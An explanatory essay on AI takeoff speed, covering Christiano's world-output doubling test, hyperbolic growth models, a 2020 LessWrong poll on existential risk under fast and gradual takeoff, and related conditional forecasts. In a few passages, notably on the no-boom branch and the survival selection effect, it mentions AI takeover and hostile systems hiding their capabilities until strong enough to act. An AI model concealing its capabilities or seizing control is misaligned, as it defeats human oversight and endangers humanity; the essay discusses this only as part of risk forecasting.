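# The risk of existential catastrophe from AI under fast and gradual economic takeoff

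## What counts as a fast or a gradual takeoff

"Takeoff" is the transition from a world in which AI has little influence to one in which its influence is overwhelming. Some researchers expect it to take years, with large and growing effects on work, science and military power along the way. Others expect daily life to change little until a very capable system appears, and then to change beyond recognition within months or days. The speed of takeoff may affect the risk of existential catastrophe, so a few forecasters have estimated that risk separately for gradual and fast takeoff. Comparing their estimates requires a dividing line between the two, which is usually based on how long the world economy takes to double in size.

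World output, also called gross world product or GWP, is the total inflation-adjusted value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control of the world against human wishes, would therefore count even if people survived it, provided they had no prospect of recovery.

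Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that at least matches people at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Other definitions exist, and the choice between them can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date in that survey was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

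A conditional forecast is the probability someone gives to one event, assuming that another happens. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to a fast takeoff, and a 5% chance to a fast takeoff that ends in existential catastrophe. Her conditional forecast of catastrophe, given a fast takeoff, is 5 divided by 20, or 25%. This doesn't imply that she thinks a fast takeoff is likely, or that the speed itself would cause the catastrophe. A sudden leap in output would also be evidence about what kind of AI had arrived, which could raise or lower her estimate.

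Takeoff speed is separate from timelines, which are forecasts of when AGI arrives. A person can expect AGI next year and a gradual takeoff, or AGI in 2070 and an abrupt one. Sarma and colleagues cite *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AGI comes very soon, as an example that may still be consistent with a gradual takeoff. The older term for gradual takeoff, "slow takeoff", makes it easy to confuse speed with timelines. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* points out that a smooth takeoff could well finish sooner in calendar time than an abrupt one, because AI would be helping to build better AI throughout instead of only near the end.

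### Christiano's test

Matthew Barnett (2020), in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, collected about a dozen meanings of the word after finding that people who argued for a slow or a fast takeoff often meant quite different things. The best known of the older definitions is from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom measures the time from when a system is roughly as capable as a human to when it vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The starting point is hard to identify. Tobias Baumann, whose own proposal Barnett includes, argued that AI will probably pass people in some domains well before it passes them in others, so there may be no single moment at which it reaches human level.

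In his February 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered a test that avoids this problem. He defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval "before the first 1 year interval in which world output doubles". He expected the same pattern at lower speeds, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. Takeoff is fast if output doubles in one year without a complete four-year doubling first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes the definition in full to explain the distinction.

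Christiano chose output because it is simple and because he thought it would move together with the things people worry about. Very powerful AI will have many consequences, and faster growth is one that statisticians can measure. He called it a good barometer for other transformative effects, among them large military advantages. (Daniel Kokotajlo disputes this in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*.)

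The choice rested on Christiano's prediction that someone will build AI strong enough to make the world economy grow by perhaps 50% in a year before anyone builds AI strong enough to make it grow by 100%. He argued that the gap is likely to be years, rather than months or decades. If so, the most powerful systems will arrive in a world already in visible upheaval.

The definition concerns economic growth, but it also matters for safety. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the practical difference. In a gradual takeoff, people have time to test systems slightly below human level, watch how they behave and bring governments on board, though no single actor has much control over the result. In a sudden takeoff, researchers must have their safety methods ready beforehand because they cannot use trial and error on the real system,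 and whoever builds the first such system may alone determine the result.

### Doubling times and growth rates

Most people know economic growth as a percentage per year. If output grows at a steady annual rate g, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 years |
| 9% | about 8 years |
| 19% | about 4 years |
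| 41% | about 2 years |
| 100% | 1 year |

World output currently doubles about every 25 years, a growth rate of a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years would require growth more than six times as fast. Economists and forecasters often call growth "explosive" when it passes 30% a year. At 30%, output doubles in about 2.6 years, which is between Christiano's two thresholds.

The definition needs some care because the rates in the table are averages. An economy can double in four years without growing by exactly 19% in any one of them.

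### What "before" has to mean

Two imaginary economies both start with an output of 100. The first grows by 10%, 15%, 25% and 40% in successive years, and the second by 3%, 3%, 4% and 100%.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating economy | 100 | 110 | 127 | 158 | 221 |
| Leaping economy | 100 | 103 | 106 | 110 | 221 |

Both economies have multiplied their output by 2.21 in four years. The accelerating economy did so without ever doubling in one year. If it had no one-year doubling earlier in its history, it has had a gradual takeoff, whatever it does next. The leaping economy grew by about 10% over three years and then doubled in the fourth. Its takeoff has to count as fast, since it doubled within four years only because it doubled in the last one, and people living there would have had almost no warning from the growth figures.

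The test gives the opposite answer if "before" is misread. If it meant only that the four-year interval starts earlier, every growing economy that doubled in one year would pass, because it would also have at least doubled over the four years ending with that year. Requiring only that the four-year doubling finish earlier does not help either. Suppose the leaping economy also grew by 3% in the year before the table begins, and that growth within each year is smooth. Then the economy completes a four-year doubling nearly eight weeks before it completes the one-year doubling. Any economy that was growing beforehand would likewise complete a four-year doubling first, so a fast takeoff would be impossible on this reading too.

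The four-year doubling must therefore end before the one-year doubling begins. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) uses this rule, and so does Kokotajlo's essay. The leaping economy fails the test because its output rose by less than 14% in the four years before the leap, far short of doubling.

Other cases fall much closer to the line. Suppose the world economy grows by 5%, 10%, 15% and 25% in successive years, then by 100% in the fifth. Output rises by 66% in the first four years, far more than it ever has in so short a time, but the takeoff still counts as fast because output hasn't doubled before the fifth year. People would have had four years of increasingly strange economic news. The label "fast takeoff" also covers scenarios in which people have no warning at all, and a forecast that uses the label averages over both.

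### Growth that keeps accelerating

Some of the arbitrariness goes away if growth follows a regular curve. The simplest curve that speeds up as it goes is

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

where Y is output, t is time, a is a positive constant that sets the overall pace, and b governs how strongly growth feeds on itself. Dividing both sides by Y shows that the growth rate is aY^b. When b is zero the rate never changes, which is ordinary exponential growth. When b is 1 the rate is proportional to output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. For any b above zero mathematicians call the growth hyperbolic.

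Solving the equation gives the time that output needs to go from Y to 2Y:

T(Y) = (1 − 2^(−b)) / (abY^b)

Replacing Y with 2Y gives the time for the next doubling, from 2Y to 4Y. This multiplies the denominator by 2^b and changes nothing else, so each doubling takes 2^b times as long as the one after it.

Suppose one doubling takes exactly a year. The previous doubling took 2^b years and ended when the one-year doubling began, as the definition requires. Since 2^b is at most four years when b is at most 2, takeoff on a hyperbolic curve is gradual when b is 2 or less and fast when b is greater.

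| b | Successive doubling times, in years | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | gradual |
| 2 | 64, 16, 4, 1 | gradual, only just |
| 3 | 512, 64, 8, 1 | fast |

The result also explains Christiano's remark about eight-year and two-year doublings. Only the ratio of four to one matters on such a curve, so an economy that passes the test with one pair of doubling times passes it with any pair in the same ratio. Even a fast takeoff on such a curve has some run-up. With b equal to 3, output grows by about 65% in the four years before the one-year doubling. An economy that goes straight from 3% growth to 100% does not follow any curve of this kind with a modest b.

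*Hyperbolic growth*, a post on Christiano's blog, uses long-run estimates of world output to argue that growth has accelerated enormously but gradually over human history. Measured in doublings of output instead of calendar years, about half of history falls within the rapid accelerations around the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The post acknowledges that growth had been slowing for the forty years before it was published, so no single value of b fits the whole record.

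AI Impacts applied a general version of the test to the historical record, asking whether output had ever doubled in n years without first doubling in 4n years or less. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without having previously doubled in 4,000 years or less, and it seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC without having previously doubled in 24,000 years or less. The estimates for these periods are sparse, especially for the older case, which coincides with the beginning of farming. Every later acceleration, including the industrial revolution, was gradual by this standard, so a fast takeoff would be unprecedented in the last five thousand years, though perhaps not in earlier history.

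The curve reaches infinite output in a finite time, so it can describe at most a limited period of history. With b equal to 1, output becomes infinite two years after the start of the one-year doubling. The post *hyperbolic takeoff* applies the idea to the period that matters here, in which AI does a growing share of the work. It argues that human effort is currently the main bottleneck in AI development and that automation mostly assists human researchers without replacing them, so better AI does little to speed up the next round of AI. The feedback becomes strong only when AI output can be used to improve AI.

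### Why a gradual takeoff is still very fast

World output now takes about 25 years to double. In a gradual takeoff it would double in four years, and it has never grown at anything close to that rate. Sarma and colleagues describe Christiano's slow takeoff as "still extremely rapid by historical standards", and in Bostrom's scheme a transition of a few years would count as moderate.

Growth of this kind would probably require machines that build more machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a toy example in which automated factories can copy themselves in two years, and three quarters of them are doing so at any time. The number of factories then grows by a factor of 1.75 every two years. It doubles roughly every two and a half years, well within the four-year threshold, even with no new inventions after the first factory.

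Steady technical progress can also look sudden in the output figures. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. The AI part may grow very quickly and quite steadily for years while it is too small to matter to the total. By the time it shows up in world output, it is about to dominate, and the economy doubles in one year without having doubled over the previous four.

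In a reply to that post, Christiano worked out when this happens. If AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output also triples every year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output, because the total then rises from 2 units to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI produced about one eighty-first of what people did, and the total was barely above 1 unit. Growth in AI output alone therefore almost doubled the total over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling, so the takeoff is gradual.

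The takeoff counts as fast if AI output grows tenfold each year while human output grows by 3%. The first one-year doubling of total output then begins when AI produces only about an eighth as much as people do, and total output has risen by 26% in the preceding four years. In this simple model, the dividing line between gradual and fast is close to a tripling of AI output each year.

Christiano thought the real economy would differ from the model in some ways that make takeoff more gradual and others that make it faster. People and AI may produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone, which would bring economic gains forward and make takeoff more gradual. AI research also needs chips and large experiments, which will not multiply as quickly as AI workers. On the other hand, a far larger share of AI systems than of people may work on AI research. If half of all AI output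 went back into AI research, progress could speed up once AI matched the labour of millions of people, long before it matched billions.

He thought AI revenue was probably the largest unknown. If it reaches tens of trillions of dollars before AI becomes transformative, a gradual takeoff is very likely. If it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, much depends on how investors value what comes next. He also expected some reasonable measures of output to show a fast takeoff and others a gradual one, depending on how they price AI research relative to other mental work. This could make forecasts hard to settle, because two honest statisticians could look at the same decade and disagree about which kind of takeoff had occurred.

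### When neither doubling happens

*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* reports that Christiano defined fast takeoff as the negation of slow takeoff. Read literally, that would count a world that grows by 3% a year forever as a fast takeoff, because it never has the four-year doubling that slow takeoff requires before the first one-year doubling. Barnett therefore added a category called "no takeoff", in which growth never accelerates to a very high level, perhaps 30% a year, after the development of AI.

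His 30% threshold does not quite match the doubling test, because growth that settled at 25% a year would stay below it and still double output in a little over three years. Conditional forecasts are cleaner if they sort futures by the doublings themselves. Takeoff is gradual if a four-year doubling is complete before any one-year doubling begins, even if no one-year doubling ever follows. It is fast if a one-year doubling begins before any four-year doubling is complete. In the remaining futures, the no-boom branch, output never doubles within four years.

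A future can fall in the no-boom branch because AI falls short of expectations, or because growth rises to 6% or 10% and stays there. Barnett notes that growth has slowed since the 1960s despite personal computers and the internet, which people might have expected to transform the economy. He also warns that "no takeoff" does not mean superintelligent machines will never exist, since they might exist without changing growth rates.

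The branch also includes futures in which a catastrophe comes before the boom. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of extinction from AI, doubts that moderately capable systems will raise output much. Regulators can keep them out of wide use, and a system with hostile aims has reason to hide what it can do until it is strong enough to act. He has said that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. In such a future, output grows at its usual pace until the catastrophe.

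If AI wipes out humanity before any economic boom, whether that future belongs in the no-boom branch depends on whether output still counts after people are gone. The Astral Codex Ten essay allows for GDP "as measured by AIs, after humans have been wiped out". If machines then built factories very quickly, world output on that measure would double within a year with no earlier four-year doubling, and the same extinction would count as a fast takeoff. A forecaster who stops counting output when people die will therefore give a lower probability of catastrophe in a fast takeoff, and a higher one in the no-boom branch, than one who keeps counting, even if the two agree about everything that will happen.

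## The 2020 poll that asked the question, and what a coherent answer requires

In November 2020 Amanda Ngo and Ben Pace posted *AGI Predictions* on LessWrong, a forum whose readers have long been interested in the risks of advanced AI. The post collected questions on which those readers disagreed, and anyone could record a probability for each by clicking a bar below it. The bars ran on Elicit, a forecasting tool that Ngo worked on at the research organisation Ought. Two of the questions concerned the chance of existential catastrophe, one under a gradual takeoff and the other under a fast one.

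Ngo and Pace's main question was whether AGI would cause an existential catastrophe. They used Ord's definition of existential catastrophe and specified that AGI meant a single unified system. They asked readers to assume that everyone then working on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would continue that work. They also asked readers to apply Christiano's test, which is whether output will double over four years before it first doubles in one year. Readers then gave their probability of catastrophe if the four-year doubling came first, and again if output doubled in one year without an earlier four-year doubling.

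The three questions about doubling originally referred to world "GDP growth" doubling, when Ngo and Pace meant world GDP. One reader pointed out that growth doubles whenever it goes from 0.5% a year to 1%, which can happen in any ordinary recovery. Ngo, who wrote on the forum as Amandango, agreed and added corrected questions. She kept the originals because people had already answered them, so there are two sets of answers.

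The corrected wording was still looser than Christiano's test, as AI Impacts quotes it, because it left out the word "complete". That made "before" easier to misread. The reader who caught the mistake about growth also suspected that the next doubling of output would most likely follow a severe war or depression. If output fell from 100 to 50 and recovered within four years, that recovery would meet the condition for a gradual takeoff even if AI had played no part.

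### Who answered, and how

Any LessWrong reader could take part, whatever they knew about AI. They could see earlier answers, with usernames attached, before giving their own. One reader objected that this might influence people heavily and suggested hiding the votes until afterwards. Another said they were trying this time not to be swayed too much by others' predictions.

Answers to the main question varied widely. At one point the three highest were 85%, 80% and 76%, and the reader who gave 85% wondered why everyone else was so optimistic. Others explained their answers of 58% and 40%. Daniel Kokotajlo gave 53%, or 93% if the existing alignment community stopped its work. When someone questioned the difference, he said he had made both judgements quickly and intuitively, but on reflection he stood by the pessimistic one.

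The definition of AGI as a unified system may also have affected the comparison between gradual and fast takeoff. One reader asked whether the question excluded several kinds of disaster, including one in which an economy run by many advanced AIs pollutes the world until people cannot live in it. Slow-building disasters like this seem more likely in a gradual takeoff than in one where a single system suddenly pulls ahead, so readers who left them out would have given too low a figure for the gradual case.

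### The average answers

The averages are still available in *elicit questions*, a file from an early version of Metaforecast, a search engine for forecasts. Amandango explained that predictions made on LessWrong went into Elicit's database by default, and the file lists them under the poll's wording. The averages date from no later than 28 January 2021, when *Updated polymarket & elicit fetchers* (NunoSempere, 2021) revised the program that had collected them.

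| Question | Average | Forecasts | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AGI cause an existential catastrophe? | 36.85% | 158 | 102 |
| Will output double in four years before it first doubles in one? | 61.12% | 42 | 33 |
| Catastrophe if the four-year doubling comes first | 36.91% | 34 | 29 |
| Catastrophe if output doubles in one year without an earlier four-year doubling | 47.00% | 34 | 28 |

The average forecast of the risk was therefore about ten percentage points higher for a fast takeoff than for a gradual one. The program defines a plain average, so these figures are probably means of all recorded forecasts, with anyone who answered twice counted twice.

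A ten-point difference is weak evidence with so few respondents. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between two separate groups of this size would have a standard error of six or seven points. The error would be smaller if mostly the same people answered both questions. The respondents were also volunteers from one forum, so they can't be treated as a sample of experts. NunoSempere ranked Elicit sixth out of seven forecasting platforms for quality.

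Answers to the misworded questions averaged 47.38% for the four-year doubling coming first (28 people), 40.24% for catastrophe in that case (26 people) and 46.84% for catastrophe in the sudden case (24 people). Read literally, these conditions describe ordinary movements in the growth rate, which have almost no bearing on AI. Yet the figure for the sudden case is close to the 47.00% under the corrected wording, so most people probably answered from a general picture of fast takeoff and paid little attention to the exact condition.

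### Three answers determine the fourth

Commenting on *AGI Predictions*, Rafael Harth noticed that the four questions overlap. Write C for catastrophe and G for a gradual takeoff. The law of total probability then gives

P(C) = P(C | G) × P(G) + P(C | not G) × P(not G)

where P(C | G) is the probability of catastrophe given a gradual takeoff. Every future either contains a gradual takeoff or doesn't, so the overall risk is the average of the risks in the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is. It follows that the overall risk can never be higher than both conditional risks or lower than both. Anyone who has answered three of the questions can work out the remaining one:

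P(C | not G) = [P(C) − P(C | G) × P(G)] / [1 − P(G)]

Harth's intuitive answer for the sudden case was 0.41. His other three answers implied 0.476, and he decided to enter the calculated figure.

Pablo Stafforini replied that this was the wrong correction. The sudden case came last, but that is no reason to trust its answer less than the other three. He recommended revising all four answers together to make them as intuitive as possible while still consistent with one another.

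When a forecaster's answers are inconsistent, it matters a good deal which one she changes. Suppose she starts with 40% for catastrophe overall, 60% for a gradual takeoff, 35% for catastrophe if takeoff is gradual and 41% if it isn't. The first three imply 47.5% for the last, close to Harth's result. She could restore consistency by changing any one of the four.

| Answer she changes | From | To |
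|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe if takeoff is not gradual | 41% | 47.5% |
| Catastrophe overall | 40% | 37.4% |
| Catastrophe if takeoff is gradual | 35% | 39.3% |
| Probability of a gradual takeoff | 60% | 16.7% |

Changing the overall risk requires the smallest adjustment, under three points. It also keeps her original six-point gap between the two conditional answers, whereas Harth's method would double it to 12.5 points. Changing the probability of a gradual takeoff would mean abandoning her view of the future almost entirely to fix a small inconsistency.

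Harth's method also magnifies errors. With a gradual takeoff at 60%, each point of error in the overall risk moves the calculated answer by 2.5 points. If she thought a gradual takeoff 90% likely, one point of error would move it by ten. The less likely a case is, the less a forecaster can learn about its risk from her overall estimate. She does better to think about that case directly and use the formula as a check.

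The poll's averages fail this check. If every outcome other than a gradual takeoff counts as a fast one, the averages for the three questions about doubling imply an overall risk of 0.6112 × 36.91% + 0.3888 × 47.00%, or 40.8%. The recorded average for overall risk is 36.85%, which is below both conditional averages and would be incoherent for a single forecaster who considered only those two cases.

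This doesn't prove that any individual was inconsistent. Three times as many people answered the question about overall risk, and the larger group may have been less worried. Averages can also be inconsistent with each other even when each person's answers are consistent. Suppose one forecaster gives 90% to a gradual takeoff, with a 10% risk of catastrophe if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, for a total risk of 11%. Another gives 10% to a gradual takeoff, with risks of 60% and 80%, for a total of 78%. The average of their totals is 44.5%, but the total calculated from their averaged answers is 42.5%.

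### The missing third case

The mismatch also arises because Harth's equation requires the risk given that takeoff is not gradual, whereas Ngo and Pace asked about the risk given a one-year doubling of output without an earlier four-year doubling. These conditions differ because output might never double that quickly. This no-boom case counts as "not gradual", but neither of the two conditional questions covers it.

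A forecaster who sorts the future into all three branches might give these answers:

| Branch | Probability | Risk of catastrophe within it | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual takeoff | 45% | 20% | 9% |
| Fast takeoff | 25% | 45% | 11.25% |
| No boom | 30% | 35% | 10.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 30.75% |

Her overall risk is 30.75%. Her risk given "not gradual" combines the lower two branches, which together have a probability of 55% and contribute 21.75 points of risk. Dividing 21.75 by 55 gives 39.5%. Her answer to the poll's question about a sudden takeoff should still be 45%.

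If she applied Harth's formula to her answers of 30.75%, 45% and 20%, she would get 39.5% and wrongly conclude that her 45% was too high, when her beliefs were already consistent. She could just as easily make the opposite mistake by applying her 45% to everything outside the gradual branch, which would give a total of 33.75%, three points too high.

Harth's original intuition of 41% for a fast takeoff might have been sound too. The 47.6% he calculated was really the average risk across fast takeoff and no boom. If he thought those two equally likely, 41% would fit with his other answers as long as he put the risk with no boom at about 54%, a natural view for someone who expects catastrophe to come before the growth.

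With three branches, a forecaster's answers to the poll's four questions are no longer enough to determine her beliefs. She also has to give either the probability of a fast takeoff or the risk in the no-boom branch, since each determines the other once the four answers are fixed. In the example, her four answers would be consistent with any probability of fast takeoff from zero up to about 48%.

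The same freedom can reconcile the poll's averages. The 61.12% probability of a gradual takeoff leaves 38.88%. If that splits evenly between fast takeoff and no boom, a risk of about 27% in the no-boom branch brings the total down to the recorded 36.85%. That risk would make sense if respondents mostly pictured a world in which AI had disappointed. One respondent said their overall estimate was moderate partly because there are many ways AGI might never arrive, such as a loss of interest in AI research or a deadly pandemic. But the even split is an assumption, and the mismatch could instead come from differences between the groups of respondents.

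There is some evidence that forecasters take the no-boom branch seriously. In October 2025, 174 forecasters on Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), a question on a public forecasting site, collectively gave a 58% chance that world GDP would grow by at least 30% in some year within 15 years of human-level AI, leaving a 42% chance that it wouldn't. Some of that 42% could still be gradual takeoff, which doesn't require 30% growth in any year, so the probability of the no-boom branch may be lower.

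### Surviving long enough to see the boom

A reader called Veedrac made a different objection to Harth's equation. Veedrac thought it quite likely that AI would kill everyone before output that matters to people had time to rise so fast. To answer either conditional question, Veedrac therefore had to assume that this view was wrong. If people survive even a few years alongside AI capable of doubling the economy, things are probably less bad than Veedrac feared.

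This is a selection effect. In most futures that satisfy either condition, no catastrophe has interrupted the growth, so these futures are not a representative sample of all the futures a forecaster thinks possible.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose AI is equally likely to be harmless or dangerous, and dangerous AI has a 30% chance each year of causing a catastrophe until one occurs. Suppose also that a catastrophe stops growth, and that the speed of growth doesn't affect the danger. Dangerous AI will eventually cause a catastrophe, so the overall risk is 50%.

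Now the forecaster learns that output has doubled in one year and that people have survived. People would always survive that year if the AI were harmless, and would survive it 70% of the time if the AI were dangerous, so the probability that the AI is dangerous falls to 0.7 / 1.7, or 41%. If she learns instead that people have survived a four-year doubling, the chance of surviving that long with dangerous AI is only 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the probability that the AI is dangerous falls to 0.24 / 1.24, or 19%.

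Her answers would be 50% overall, 41% for a fast takeoff and 19% for a gradual one. Both conditional risks are lower than the overall risk, which would be incoherent if fast and gradual takeoff were the only branches. It is coherent here because there is a third branch, no boom, which contains all the catastrophes that cut a doubling short. Her answers for fast and gradual takeoff differ by 22 percentage points, although speed has no effect on the danger in this model. They differ because humanity must survive longer to complete a four-year doubling than a faster one.

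The real conditions are less simple than the model's. Someone who keeps counting output after humanity is gone will include some futures in which nobody survived the doubling. Dangerous systems might also wait until they are strong enough to act, which would make a few peaceful years weaker evidence than the model assumes. Veedrac's pattern doesn't appear in the poll's averages, where the overall risk was slightly lower than both conditional risks, but it could describe some of the respondents.

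### Finding out the speed and changing it

Subtracting the poll's 37% from its 47% compares futures that turn out to be fast with futures that turn out to be gradual. Those futures probably differ in many ways besides speed, so the 10-point gap probably doesn't measure how much safer the world would be if AI progress slowed down.

A sudden leap in output might mean that AGI arrived early, before researchers had done much work on safety, or that one developer was far ahead of the rest and nobody outside could check its work. People answering the poll had such possibilities in mind. On average, 86 people gave a 61.63% chance that a single AGI or AGI project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination.

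Another invented example separates the effect of speed from the effect of the conditions that speed is evidence of. It omits the no-boom branch, and the danger depends entirely on whether one developer is far ahead.

| | One developer far ahead | Several developers level |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 70% |
| Chance of a fast takeoff | 70% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe, at any speed | 60% | 25% |

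The total probability of a fast takeoff is 35%. In three fifths of those cases one developer is far ahead, so the risk given a fast takeoff is 46%. In gradual takeoffs several developers are usually level, and the risk is about 30%. A forecaster with these beliefs would report a gap of 16 percentage points.

Suppose governments now find a way to make every fast takeoff gradual without changing who is ahead. The overall risk stays at 35.5%. Someone who took the gap in risk between fast and gradual takeoff as a measure of what slowing down achieves would have expected the overall risk to fall to 30%. Breaking up the leading developer's advantage would have cut it to 25%, even with takeoff as fast as before.

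The gap between the two answers could also be biased the other way, understating the benefit of slowing down. Intense competition between well-matched developers might spread the economic gains over several years while pushing all of them to cut corners on safety. Gradual takeoffs would then look more dangerous than their speed alone makes them. Without knowing what each respondent associated with fast growth, we can't tell from the averages whether ten points overestimates or underestimates the effect of speed.

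In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) directly address how accelerating technology would change the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. They argue that acceleration can reduce that chance even if it raises the risk in the short run.

Ngo and Pace also asked a causal question, but about safety work rather than takeoff speed. They asked how likely AGI was to cause an existential catastrophe if everyone in the alignment community stopped trying to improve AI safety on 20 November 2020. The average answer was 52.70% (95 people), about 16 points higher than the average if the work continued. The question specified who would stop, what work they would give up and when, so a forecaster could try to trace the consequences, although one reader said they had misread it and lowered their answer.

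A comparable question about takeoff would have to name the policy that slows it. An international limit on the computing power used to train AI might give researchers more time and narrow the largest developer's lead. A law that delayed the use of AI in ordinary businesses could hold back world output for years while the most capable systems kept improving in laboratories. Either policy might turn a fast takeoff into a gradual one by Christiano's test, but there is no reason to expect both to have the same effect on the risk.

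## What nearby conditional forecasts show

Forecasters have more often estimated how the risk from AI depends on factors correlated with takeoff speed, such as the year AGI arrives, how capable AI is by 2030 or how much world output grows in a single year. None of these is Christiano's test, and some are very different from it. But these forecasts come from more varied groups than the readers who answered the 2020 poll, and several are recent.

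### A jump within a week

One early estimate does concern takeoff speed. In August 2019 Rohin Shah, then a PhD student working on AI safety at Berkeley, guessed that there was an 80 to 90% chance of things going well without extra work by people worried about the long-term future (AI Impacts, *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, 2019). He said this estimate depended most on takeoff being gradual. If AI went from below human level to far beyond it within a week, he would expect "70% of doom or something, maybe more". He trusted that number even less than his others, because he had no clear picture of what such a world would be like.

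The two estimates are consistent only if he thought such a jump unlikely. A jump that carries a 70% risk adds 0.7 times its probability to the overall risk. If the overall risk is 10%, the probability of the jump is at most 10/70, or about 14%. If the overall risk is 20%, the limit is about 29%.

A jump within a week is also much more extreme than most takeoffs that Christiano's test counts as fast, some of which follow several years of unusual growth. Shah's 70% is therefore probably higher than he would have given for fast takeoff in general.

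*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a May 2023 entry in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, sorts AI catastrophes by how intense the competition was, how fast takeoff was, whether one system dominated and whether the AI was misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its makers did not intend. Its estimated chance of misalignment is 65 to 80% in the fast-takeoff scenarios and 50 to 65% in the slow ones. Using the entry's own weights, the average is 72% for fast takeoff and 58% for slow.

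These forecasts all assume that an AGI-related catastrophe has already happened, so they describe what kind of catastrophe to expect at each takeoff speed, not how likely one is. Under the entry's weights, 42% of catastrophes happen in fast takeoffs. Whether fast takeoff is riskier than slow takeoff then depends on how likely each is. If fast takeoff has a 30% chance and slow takeoff 70%, catastrophe is about 1.7 times as likely in a fast takeoff as in a slow one. If each has a 50% chance, catastrophe is about a quarter less likely in a fast takeoff.

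### The year AGI arrives

In 2022 Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later worked on *AI 2027*, asked readers of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived in each of five periods. His own answers fell by five percentage points with each later period, from 65% for AGI before 2025 to 45% for AGI after 2060. Weighting these answers by the probability he gave each period produced an overall risk of 50.45%, close to the 50% he had started with.

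Lifland explained why the date mattered only moderately to him. He divided the half of futures that go well into three groups:

- In 10% of all futures, alignment turns out not to be very hard, and extra time makes little difference.
- In 20%, researchers solve it mainly through difficult technical work, and extra time helps most.
- In the remaining 20%, they also need governments and companies to coordinate and slow down.

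He wasn't sure a later date would help with coordination. By then, the leading developers might be people who aren't concerned about alignment, but a longer wait would probably bring more warning shots, meaning visible and harmful failures that people survive and can learn from.

Other respondents differed in how much the date mattered to them as well as in how worried they were.

| Respondent | Before 2025 | 2025–2030 | 2030–2040 | 2040–2060 | After 2060 |
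|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 95% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Habryka | 92% | 92% | 89% | 87% | no answer |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 73% | 53% | 41% | 30% | 28% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% |
| Richard Korzekwa | 59% | 39% | 27% | 18% | 14% |
| Quintin Pope | 7% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |

Quintin Pope's estimates fell only slightly in percentage points, but they were already low. Odds, the chance of catastrophe divided by the chance of avoiding it, allow a fairer comparison. Between the first period and the last, the odds fell by a factor of 1.8 for Pope, 2.3 for Lifland, 7 for Greenblatt and 19 for Kokotajlo. Pope and Lifland gave similar estimates of how much a later date would help, although they disagreed enormously about the danger.

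A few people thought that AGI could be riskier if it arrived later. matthew.vandermerwe put the risk at 28% if AGI arrived before 2025 and 63% if it arrived after 2060. sbowman's estimate fell from 25% to 15% for AGI in the 2030s, then rose to 45% for AGI after 2060.

The poll received about 40 answers for each period, and the median fell from 87% for the earliest to 34% for the latest. These medians are rough because Kokotajlo appears twice under different usernames, not everyone answered for every period, and at least one reader asked what definition of AGI to use. As in 2020, the respondents were volunteers from forums where many people already worried about AI.

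Forecasters on Metaculus gave lower figures for the same five periods. In Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022), which opened in October 2022, they put the risk at 50% for AGI before 2025, 50% for 2025 to 2029, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040 to 2059 and 15% for 2060 to 2099. Almost the whole decline comes between the late 2020s and the 2040s, after which further delay seems to reduce the risk very little. The first forecast no longer applies because that period is over. The others are weakened by a lack of incentive for accuracy, since no one would survive to reward a correct forecast of extinction.

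McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, assumed instead that the risk falls linearly the later superintelligence arrives. He put the risk at 50% if it arrived in 2022, between the 90% or more he expected with no alignment work and Ord's 10%, which assumes a good deal of future work. He then guessed that each further year of research would remove about one percentage point, so solving the problem would take around fifty years. The risk falls about half as fast in Lifland's answers. McAleese called his estimates very uncertain and aimed only to get the order of magnitude right.

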